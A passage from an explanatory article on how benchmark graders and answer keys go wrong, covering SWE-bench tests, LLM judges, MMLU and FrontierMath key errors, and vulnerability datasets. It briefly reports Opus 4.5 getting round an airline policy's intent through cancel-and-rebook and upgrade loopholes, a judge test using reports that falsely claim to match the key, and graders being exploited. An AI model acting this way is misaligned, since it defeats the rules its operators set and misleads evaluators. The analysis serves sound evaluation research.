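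Estimating how often rules fail in these ways takes a sample of ordinary answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four math datasets and labelled them with GPT-4o. They then tested three rule-based graders on answers from a strong model. More than 99% of the answers that the graders accepted were correct, but the graders also rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and up to 22% on the most difficult dataset. False rejections were more common for stronger models, which solve complicated problems whose answers the rules handle badly. r therefore differs between systems, and a rule-based grader can understate the better system's lead.

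Rule-based graders do worse outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers from many subjects that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and a rule-based grader accepted only 22.2% of them. It did worst on lists and short texts. Gemini may have wrongly accepted some of the answers, so the false-rejection rate could be well below 78%.

### Hidden software tests

Programming benchmarks usually run the submitted code instead of comparing it with a reference solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check that the model's change solves the problem and doesn't break anything else. But these tests come from the same update as the original programmers' fix and can depend on details of that fix.

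OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit behind the 59.4% figure given earlier. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation and so rejected working code. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not specify. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

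In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of code ignored Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the original fix but not in the problem description. If a model solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the tests crash before they check anything. Another problem came from an update that fixed three bugs, but the problem description covers only one. Models often fix that bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

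OpenAI had tried to remove such tests in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select these 500. The remaining flaws also favor models that have seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the release notes that introduced it. A model without this knowledge could write equally good code and fail.

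Wrong programs can also pass tests, because tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems sampled. Adding tests helps, but new tests can be faulty too. Extended tests for another benchmark, MBPP, rejected programs that the original tests had passed, but inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong.

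Sometimes a task's instructions don't match what its grader checks. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. In some tasks from the evaluator METR, the instructions told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that only reached that score failed.

### A valid route that the test did not foresee

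Anthropic's guide recommends grading what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. That would have helped on CORE-Bench, where Opus 4.5 often used a correct technique that the benchmark's builders hadn't expected. It doesn't settle the earlier airline case from τ2-bench, where the outcome itself is in dispute.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 describes a test in which an airline's policy did not allow changes to basic economy bookings, and the agent was supposed to refuse them. The model found two ways around this. It could cancel the booking and make a new one for the desired date. It could also upgrade the passenger to a higher cabin and then change the flight, because the policy allowed upgrades and allowed flight changes in that cabin. Sometimes it downgraded the passenger again afterward.

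Each step complied with the policy's wording, so the test rejected a solution that was valid in that sense. But Anthropic says the policy was designed to prevent this result. When its researchers added that the airline wanted to block every route to a change, the behavior stopped. Accepting these solutions would make the grader fairer to models that follow the written rules, but it would also reward agents for defeating the rules' purpose. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models, which seems right as long as the policy leaves open whether such solutions are allowed.

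### Two judges on Omni-MATH-2

A language model can recognize equivalent answers that no rule covers, and it is often the only practical automatic grader for free-form text, such as a description of a security flaw. But language models are typically too lenient as graders. Gupta and Joshi report that some models approved responses that contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:". Llama-3-70B accepted such empty responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. Newer models are lenient in subtler ways. Vals AI, which tests how well models grade student work, found that its ten top-ranked models all miss real errors more often than they deduct points for correct work.

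In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge can matter. They first revised Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, to create Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with a single reference answer. Of the tagged problems, 115 ask for a proof, 61 involve an image, 54 ask for an estimate and 25 should be deleted, with some overlap.

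Some grades on the tagged problems were plainly unfair. On 28 of the image problems, GPT-5 replied that it needed the missing figure, and a manual check confirmed this. One judge marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong. On an estimation problem, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 points out of 25 under the contest's formula, but the judge compared it with the exact number and gave it no credit.

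The researchers then had five models answer the 4,181 untagged problems, and two judges graded the same answers. One judge was Omni-Judge, a low-cost model that the original benchmark's creators had trained for grading, and the other was GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
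| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro moves from third place to first when GPT-5 mini replaces Omni-Judge as the judge. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge gave Gemini a score 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but gave Kimi a score almost 4 points higher. The error rates r and f varied between the models, so applying the same correction to every model could not fix the scores.

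Two judges can also give similar totals while disagreeing on many individual answers. GPT-5's two scores differ by only about 44 answers, but the judges disagreed on 338. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

Two mathematicians audited 100 of these 338 disagreements. They blamed 14 on the dataset, mostly because the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. With those excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, which corresponds to 81 of 84. Usually it had failed to recognise whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6. Other cases were much harder, including one where the reference answer was a sum of n terms, each the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1, and the model had simplified this to n(n + 1)/3, rounded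 up. The mathematicians needed a proof to confirm that the two are equal.

The 96.4% applies only to the answers on which the judges disagreed, which were 8% of GPT-5's total. The audit therefore implies that Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 7% of GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong. On difficult cases, the mathematicians also consulted a panel of language models that included GPT-5, whose answers they were checking. That may have biased some verdicts, though probably not enough to explain such a lopsided result.

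GPT-5 mini was wrong as a judge in about 12 of the 100 cases, and 9 of those involved errors in the dataset. A judge that compares answers with the key more accurately will also repeat the key's mistakes more often. For example, one problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of solutions. GPT-5 mini, which was told to trust the key, marked this answer wrong, while Omni-Judge accepted it for a bad reason.

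### Adding valid answers to the key

Benchmark builders can keep a strict grader and give it more answers to accept. One example is the set of 200 Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026). Each puzzle gives three clues to a single word, such as a football coach, an egg liqueur and a profession for *advocaat*. The grader ignores capitalisation and surrounding spaces but otherwise requires an exact match.

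The researchers first reviewed every rejected answer from three models and one person. They found valid alternatives in 3 of 28 rejected answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, 3 of 47 from GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of 188 from the weak Fietje 2 model. One puzzle's clues were a car model, a type of aircraft and a wild animal. The answer key gave *eend* (duck), but Luna's answer, *jaguar*, fits the car and animal clues better.

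Van Noord and Voors realized that reviewing only a few models' wrong answers was unfair to the other models. The full set contained 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to check, so they reviewed the 532 remaining answers that had appeared at least six times. They accepted three more, all plurals or verb forms of the word in the answer key. They then rescored every system with the seven new answers. The results changed only slightly, since seven puzzles out of 200 can't raise any score by more than 3.5 points.

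Reviewing only answers that appeared at least six times still puts unusual answers at a disadvantage, though a single model could reach that threshold because each model saw every puzzle in six clue orders. If the unreviewed answers were valid as often as the 532 reviewed ones, about a hundred valid answers would remain, each given at most five times among tens of thousands of attempts. Exact matching works well for these puzzles because the builders chose clues that pointed to one word. The CORE-Bench team, by contrast, describes hand-checking only one model's answers and acknowledges that changing the scoring makes comparisons over time difficult.

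### Loosening a grader and checking the result

Loosening a grader usually reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. Huang, Zeng and colleagues limited the increase in false acceptances by using a language model to check only the answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. This combination accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

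A better judge can recover more correct answers while being wrong in a smaller share of its approvals. One general model with 7 billion parameters recovered 59% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, but 21% of the answers it approved were wrong. A smaller model trained specifically for grading recovered 86%, and only 10% of its approvals were wrong. However, some judges trained for grading were easier to exploit when they supplied the rewards for training another model.

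Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels on 1,000 answers with human labels and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is more informative than percentage agreement when most answers are correct. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer will agree with careful reviewers on 95% of them, but its kappa will be 0.

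Human review can estimate r and f if it covers random samples of both accepted and rejected answers. The CORE-Bench corrections concerned only answers that the grader had rejected, so they could raise the score but not lower it. An audit of disagreements between two judges, like the one for Omni-MATH-2, can't find answers that both misgraded. Adding judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

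A good result may also not carry over to other systems or harder questions. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges without a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. The judges rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. A sample of mostly easy questions would have made such rejections look rare, so researchers need to repeat the check when they test stronger models.

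If the human reviewers just compare each answer with the key, they test only whether the judge matched answers to the key correctly. When the key is wrong, the judge and the reviewers will reject the same correct answer, and their agreement will count as evidence that the judge is accurate.

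## Audits that find wrong entries in published keys

A better grader can't reveal wrong entries in a key, because it still treats the key as correct. To find them, someone has to work out the answers again. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge long used to compare language models, has more than 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and each subject needs reviewers who know it. In a post about flawed benchmark questions, Stanford AI Lab calls manual checking on this scale prohibitively expensive. Most auditors therefore use a less expensive test to pick out suspicious entries and review only those, so they miss any errors the test doesn't flag.

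### Flagging labels from a model's confidence

Confident learning is a statistical test for suspicious labels. Suppose people have labeled thousands of photographs as cats or dogs. The auditor splits the photographs into groups, trains a classifier on all the groups but one, and uses it to estimate the probability of each label for the photographs in the remaining group. The auditor repeats this for every group, so that each photograph's prediction comes from a classifier that never saw its label and so can't have memorized it.

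The auditor then calculates a threshold for each label. The threshold for "cat" is the average probability of "cat" that the classifier gave to photographs labeled as cats. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for "cat" and 0.90 for "dog." If a photograph labeled as a dog gets a 0.75 probability of being a cat, the auditor flags it as a probable cat because it passes the cat threshold. The auditor doesn't flag a photograph labeled as a cat that gets a 0.80 probability of being a dog, because the classifier is usually more confident than that about photographs labeled as dogs.

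Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied this method to ten well-known test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Six contain images (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, ImageNet and QuickDraw), three text (20news, IMDB and Amazon Reviews), and one sound clips (AudioSet). Crowd workers reviewed flagged items, choosing the original label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. They confirmed only about half of the flags as errors, so a flag justifies little more than checking the label.

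The confirmed errors averaged 3.3% of labels, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the labels the method had passed.

The study also found that smaller models tended to match the corrected labels more often than larger ones on the ImageNet images whose labels had been wrong. This is probably because the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes, which larger models have more capacity to learn. The larger ResNet-50 still beats ResNet-18 on the full corrected test set, and would fall behind only if the originally mislabeled images made up about 6% more of the test set than they do.

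### Having experts answer again

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), experts reviewed 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, without first screening for likely errors. They checked, in order, whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key named that option. The resulting set of 5,700 questions is called MMLU-Redux.

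Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error of some kind. In virology, 57% of the questions they analyzed did. Some of the errors came from copying, such as a question whose original source gives B as the answer while MMLU's key has C. Others were harder to spot, such as questions that had lost the context needed to answer them.

The reviewers also read questions that looked fine, so their figure of 6.49% estimates the error rate of the whole test, not just a minimum. At that rate, a reviewer has to read about 15 questions to find one error, compared with about two of the items that confident learning flagged. The 5,700 questions they reviewed cover only about two fifths of MMLU.

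### Twelve models against the MMLU key

Once models are better than most of the people who could check a test, their answers can be used to flag entries in the key that may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams, checking the original exam materials for every question that no more than one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models hadn't seen.

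In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied a stricter rule to MMLU. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and flagged the 69 questions on which all 12 chose the same answer and the key had a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes the results.

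MMLU-Redux's experts had already found errors in 34 of the 69 questions. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, which the earlier review hadn't covered, found wrong keys in 29, and left six unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose an option that differed from both the key and the models' answer.

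One of the 69 questions is how the purchase of a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. Their answer is standard economics, because the purchase raises consumption and lowers net exports by the same amount.

Even if the key was right in all six unresolved cases, 91% of the flags were correct. For the 34 that MMLU-Redux had covered, the experts gave their verdicts before many of these models existed, so they can't simply have deferred to the models. The models might have seen those corrections in training, since MMLU-Redux is public, but this concern doesn't apply to the 29 new errors.

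The rule missed far more wrong keys than it flagged in error. Of the 85 keys in the comparison that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34, so the rule missed 51, or 60%. Requiring so many models to be unanimous leads to many misses even if each model is very good. If each one independently gave the right answer to 93% of the wrongly keyed questions, all 12 would do so on only about 42% of them. Some models may also have memorized MMLU's original answers, and one such model is enough to prevent unanimity.

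The miss rate gives a rough idea of how many errors are left. If unanimity also catches 40% of the wrong keys among questions that MMLU-Redux didn't cover, the 29 new errors are among about 70 in total, and about 40 remain. An auditor could find more of them by flagging questions on which, say, eight of the 12 models agree on an answer that differs from the key, but would then have to review more correctly keyed questions.

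### Medical questions that every model misses

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, applied that looser rule to 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. On 107 of the questions, none of the 12 models in their main comparison gave the key's answer. On 94 of those, at least eight models agreed on the same alternative answer.

Most of the 107 came from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and PubMedQA, a set of questions to be answered yes, no or maybe from a study's abstract. Some MedMCQA questions have garbled text in their options. In PubMedQA, many disputes are about whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One PubMedQA question is whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well patients manage daily activities, is adequate on its own for judging long-term stroke outcomes. The key's answer is "yes", but all 12 models answered "no".

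No clinician ruled on these questions, so Nananukul and Kejriwal describe them as needing review rather than as errors. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited the keys for them and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. So for at least 29 of the 94 questions on which most of the models shared an alternative answer, Opus considered the key sound. On MMLU, unanimous disagreement with the key was a much more reliable sign that the key was wrong.

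### When the models share the mistake

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On one question, all four answered D, but the answer in the key is B. The key may be wrong, or the models may share a misconception.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) looked for shared misconceptions with a panel of four models from different families. The panel was unanimously wrong on none of 530 math problems and on 6 of GPQA's 198 questions. The paper classes four of the six as real mistakes that came from a convention or rule of thumb. In one, all four models reported a reaction's energy per mole when the key had it per gram. In another, they all identified the right compound but didn't specify the three-dimensional arrangement that the key required.

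Even a few shared mistakes can swamp the wrong keys. Let e be the share of keys that are wrong, d the share of those that the models unanimously oppose, and s the share of soundly keyed questions on which the models all give the same wrong answer. Then

share of flags that are real errors = e × d / (e × d + (1 − e) × s)

Suppose 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, and an audit flags 40% of those because the models unanimously disagree with them. If the models also share a mistake on 0.1% of the questions whose reference answers are correct, about 93% of the flagged answers are actually wrong. If they share a mistake on 2% of those questions, about the rate that *LLMs as a Jury* found on GPQA, only 38% are. Unanimous disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong reference answer on tests that are harder for the models.

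*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three standard tests and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, a harder test. These rates treat the key as correct, so they include some cases where the key is wrong, but wrong keys seem unlikely to account for most of the 79%.

Wrong keys also affect measurements of how often models make the same mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both marked wrong on a question, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of questions. Some of that agreement must come from wrong keys, because two models that give the correct answer to a wrongly keyed question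 are counted as sharing an error. The models unanimously contradicted the key on 134 questions, or 8.9% of the test, and the paper releases these as candidates for review.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports hand checks of three disputed GPQA questions. Independent evidence showed that the answer key was wrong for one question. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

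Asking the models to think again doesn't separate wrong keys from shared mistakes very well. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Retrieved documents that contradicted the verdict worked better, overturning 14% to 27% of wrong verdicts but only 3% to 6% of correct ones. An auditor could use such a test to decide which disputes to review first, though most of the wrong verdicts didn't change.

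### Models that favor their own answers

A model that audits a key may also favor answers like its own. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) asked models to name a word from its definition, then had Llama-3.1-70B rebuild the lists of acceptable answers for 299 English words. The Llama lists were identical to the originals for 61% of the words and longer for another 28%. When the researchers rescored the failed answers with the new lists, Llama models gained the most accepted answers. The newly accepted answers may all have been valid synonyms, but a list built by another company's model might have accepted more answers from that company's models.

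Other evidence on whether AI judges favor their own or their company's models is mixed. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) used three models to judge short answers about early reading in English and Kiswahili and found no meaningful preference for models from the judge's own company. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 newer models. Most of the claims had weakened or no longer held, but the claim that judges prefer their own output was one of only three that had grown stronger.

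The type of answer probably explains some of the difference. A judge's preferences have less influence when it compares a short factual answer with a reference than when it decides which synonyms to add to a list. The medical audit reduced the risk of favoritism toward the models under test by using a model from a company with no models in the comparison. That model could still share a misconception with the models from all the other companies.

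### FrontierMath from 7% to 42%

An auditor can also have a model examine the question, the key and the grader, and write a review for people to check. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an agent that reviews tasks this way, one at a time. It looks for gaps in the instructions, weak grading rules, and files or settings that a task needs but doesn't mention. It can therefore find a faulty task even if no model has attempted it.

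One such review examined FrontierMath, a set of original math problems that the research organization Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Models submit a short program that returns the answer, which is often a large integer or a complicated expression, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty because of an ambiguous statement, a wrong answer or a bad checking script. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that by October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. However, Epoch was collecting errors as it came across them, and wrong answers to problems that take hours to solve can go unnoticed for a long time.

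In May 2026 an AI-assisted review raised the estimated share of FrontierMath problems with errors to about a third. Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* reports that Epoch then had people review every flagged problem and advised the public to be skeptical of earlier scores. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that version 2, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

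| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The problems in Tier 4, the most difficult tier, were no worse than the others by this count, but Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty ones (37%), compared with 4% of those in Tiers 1–3.

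The errors also undermine a conclusion that Epoch drew in October 2025. Across more than 100 runs, various models had together solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch estimated that more attempts would raise this to 70% at most, allowed another 10% for faulty problems, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. With 43% of the problems faulty, that remainder could be zero. Version 2 left 57% of the problems in these tiers unchanged, the same share that models had solved. This may be a coincidence, since models could have solved some faulty problems whose stored answers were still right.

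Models' answers have since provided a check on the new key. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model is very unlikely to match a wrong entry by chance when the entry is a large integer, so each match is good evidence that the entry is right. The evidence would be weaker if a model had seen the answer, and OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

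Epoch now also audits other organizations' tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) announced the launch of these Benchmark Reviews in October. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a newer set of 68 open problems, for which Epoch uses a program to check each proof instead of relying on stored answers.

### Testing security labels by running the code

Expert audits of answer keys for security benchmarks are slow. ForkLog's *Errors Found in OpenAI’s Blockchain Benchmark* describes an audit of EVMbench by the security firm OpenZeppelin. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) automated such audits for three much larger datasets, BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. These datasets contain functions (small units of a program) labeled as vulnerable or safe, and researchers use them to train and test vulnerability detectors.

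The makers of these datasets generally labeled a function as vulnerable if a fix for a known vulnerability changed it, but a fix may also change functions that were not vulnerable. Risse and colleagues had earlier checked by hand 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of two of these datasets. They found real vulnerabilities in only 39 of the BigVul functions and 65 of the DiverseVul functions.

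VulValidate uses an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, to attack each labeled function. The agent rebuilds the program as it was just before and just after the fix. It works out what the flaw might be, writes an input that should trigger it, and runs the program with tools that detect errors such as writing outside a block of memory. If the tools detect no error, the agent revises the input and tries again. Once an attack succeeds, the agent runs it on both versions to see whether the fix stops it.

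The agent confirms a label if it can trace a real failure to the labeled function. To reject a label, it must show that its attack executed the disputed code and that its tools could have detected the flaw, and it must explain from the source code why the function isn't at fault. A failed attack alone isn't enough, because the agent may not have found the right input.

Zhang and Chen describe a fix to zstd, a widely used compression library, that changed four functions. BigVul labels all four as vulnerable, but in three of them the fix only added debugging messages. When the agent gave the fourth function an output buffer that was too small, the old version wrote one byte past the end of the buffer, while the fixed version returned an error. The agent confirmed that label and rejected the other three.

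The audit covered all 35,849 functions labeled as vulnerable in the three datasets.

| Outcome | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability confirmed | 20,510 | 57.2% |
| Label rejected | 6,819 | 19.0% |
| Attacked but undecided | 7,981 | 22.3% |
| No usable test | 539 | 1.5% |

If the agent's decisions are right, between 19% and 43% of the labels are wrong, depending on how many of the undecided and untested functions are mislabeled. Zhang and Chen checked a random sample of 581 confirmations and rejections without seeing what the agent had decided. They agreed with 545 of its decisions, disagreed with 12, and found too little evidence to judge the other 24.

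The agent's decisions were also compared with those of people outside the project. It agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 BigVul functions, for a kappa of 0.55, the same as between two separate human audits. Its kappa with the second human audit was only 0.36. In 17 of the 21 disagreements with Risse and colleagues, the agent had confirmed a vulnerability in a function that they considered secure. Risse and colleagues often thought that the reported flaw was in another function or that the change wasn't a security fix. The agent accepted any real defect in the function, even if it wasn't the one originally reported, so some of these disagreements are about what the label should mean.

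The audit did not test functions labeled as safe, so it can't measure how many vulnerabilities the datasets miss. Some of those labels may be wrong, since 2,707 of the 25,807 distinct functions labeled as vulnerable also appear somewhere in the three datasets with a "safe" label.

### Why scores move more than rankings

Correcting the key can't change the ranking when every model gave the same answer. On the 61 MMLU questions where the 12 models' shared answer was right and the key was wrong, the correction raises every model's score by 61 points out of 5,406, or 1.1 percentage points. An audit that checks only questions where all the models agree on an answer that differs from the key will therefore never find the errors that could reorder the models, because those are in questions on which the models disagree.

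In the medical study, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the 125 questions whose keys Opus had doubted, and the order of the 12 models didn't change. But 65 of them were questions that every model had missed. Removing those alone would lift the best model from 88.3% to about 90.2% and raise every other score by the same proportion, so only removing the other 60 could have changed the order.

Errors spread across a whole test can change scores much more without changing the models' ranking. If no model reproduces the wrong entries, each model's score is its true accuracy multiplied by the share of entries that are correct. In Tier 4 of FrontierMath that share was 62%, assuming that every fault cost a model the point. A model that could solve 60% of the problems would have scored 37%, and one that could solve 50% would have scored 31%. After the correction they would score 60% and 50%, if the repaired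 problems are about as hard as the rest. Both scores would rise by more than half, and the gap between them would grow from 6 points to 10.

The ranking of systems can change when some reproduce the wrong entries more often than others, as the larger image models did on ImageNet. Correcting the key can then lower scores. When Zhang and Chen tested five vulnerability detectors on the corrected labels without retraining them, F1 fell for every detector, by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul and by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul. The detectors had learned from the old labels, so many of the functions they flagged were ones that VulValidate had cleared. The range on BigVul is wide enough to reorder detectors with similar scores. Some of the decline may have occurred because the corrected sets contain a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which tends to lower F1 even if a detector is as good as before.

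Wrong keys can also change close rankings, because so few questions decide them. The four leading models in the medical study are within 1.5 percentage points, or about 46 questions, of one another. They disagree on 445 questions, and Opus doubted the keys to 60 of those. Nananukul and Kejriwal deleted the doubtful questions, so no model gained a point for a correct answer where the key was wrong. If clinicians corrected those 60 keys instead, the order of the four could still change.

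## Security tests that compare reports with a list of known vulnerabilities

VulValidate could check the vulnerabilities in an answer key but not find the ones left out, and for most real software nobody has a full list. Testers can prove a vulnerability exists by demonstrating it, but they can't prove a list is complete just because further searching finds nothing.

A single tester usually misses many vulnerabilities. The security firm NetSPI trains new testers for six months and then has them assess web applications in which its researchers have listed 184 vulnerabilities. According to NetSPI's *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools*, these trainees find 57.9% of the listed vulnerabilities on average, and 64.6% of what they report is valid. The list contains only vulnerabilities that somebody has already found, so the trainees probably find a smaller share of all the vulnerabilities in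 the applications. Experienced testers would presumably do better.

Some lists also leave out vulnerabilities on purpose. If a list includes only severe ones, a correct report of a minor one will not match any entry.

### Three ways to treat an unlisted report

A benchmark can ignore unlisted reports, count them as false, or have experts review them, and the choice can change which system ranks first. In the earlier example, the key lists 20 bugs, system A found 8 of them, and system B found 12 plus 15 unlisted ones. Suppose a system C reports 200 possible bugs, of which 16 match the key, 10 are among the unlisted bugs that B found, and 174 are false.

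| Treatment of unlisted reports | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Recall | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Count them as false | F1 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Review them and add the true ones to the key | F1 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

C wins if the benchmark ignores unlisted reports, even though 87% of C's reports are false. A wins, as before, if the benchmark counts unlisted reports as false. B wins once reviewers add the 15 missing bugs to the key, but to find those bugs they have to examine 204 unlisted reports, 184 of them from C.

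### EVMbench ignores unlisted reports

EVMbench tests AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. OpenAI released it in February 2026 with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. Most of its 117 vulnerabilities (later analyses count 120) come from Code4rena, which runs contests where auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code. In the benchmark's "detect" mode, an agent reads the code and writes a report, and a language model checks whether the report describes each listed vulnerability. The main score is recall, the share of listed vulnerabilities that the agent reports.

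The score ignores both real vulnerabilities the auditors missed and ones the agent invented, because OpenAI can't reliably tell them apart. This at least avoids penalizing agents for findings beyond the auditors' list. Measuring recall also exposes a weakness that OpenAI noticed in agents, which sometimes stopped after finding one issue instead of examining the rest of the code.

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), from Zhejiang University and the blockchain security firm BlockSec, repeated the detect test with 26 configurations, each combining a model with particular agent software and settings. In early March 2026, their best configuration, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found 57 of 120 vulnerabilities (47.5%), compared with 45.6% for the best agent in the original tests. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 47.5% was a ceiling only for the systems of that time.

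The scores depend on the judge as well as the agents. To test the judge, Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 alter the auditors' reports and gave the results to three models, GPT-5 and two newer ones. All three accepted all 120 reports that still described the right vulnerability. Of 120 reports altered enough to be wrong, GPT-5 accepted three and the newer models accepted one each. When the wrong reports opened with a claim that they matched the key, GPT-5 accepted four and the newer models again accepted one each.

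The 99.2% accuracy that Peng and colleagues cite is for the newer models, not GPT-5, which is the benchmark's actual judge. GPT-5's error rate on wrong reports is still low, at about 3%. A bigger concern is that the judge could miss more real matches than this test suggests, because a lightly altered report probably keeps much of the auditors' wording, while an agent may describe the same vulnerability in very different terms.

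Recall doesn't penalize false alarms, even when the judge matches reports to the list perfectly. Peng and colleagues point out that agents could score well by over-reporting, and that an agent with 20 findings, only three of them real, would create more work than it saves. They conclude that detection rates, including their own, probably overstate how useful the agents are. But recall also gives agents no credit for finding real vulnerabilities that the auditors missed, and any such findings would make the agents more useful than their scores suggest. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without reviewing the reports that match nothing on the list.

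Even an answer key with very reliable entries has the same limitation. Peng and colleagues built a second test from 22 incidents in which attackers had taken money, with one listed vulnerability for each. In one case, the model GLM-5 missed the listed vulnerability but reported other problems in the contract, and its score would have been the same whether or not those problems were real.

### OpenZeppelin's objections to the key

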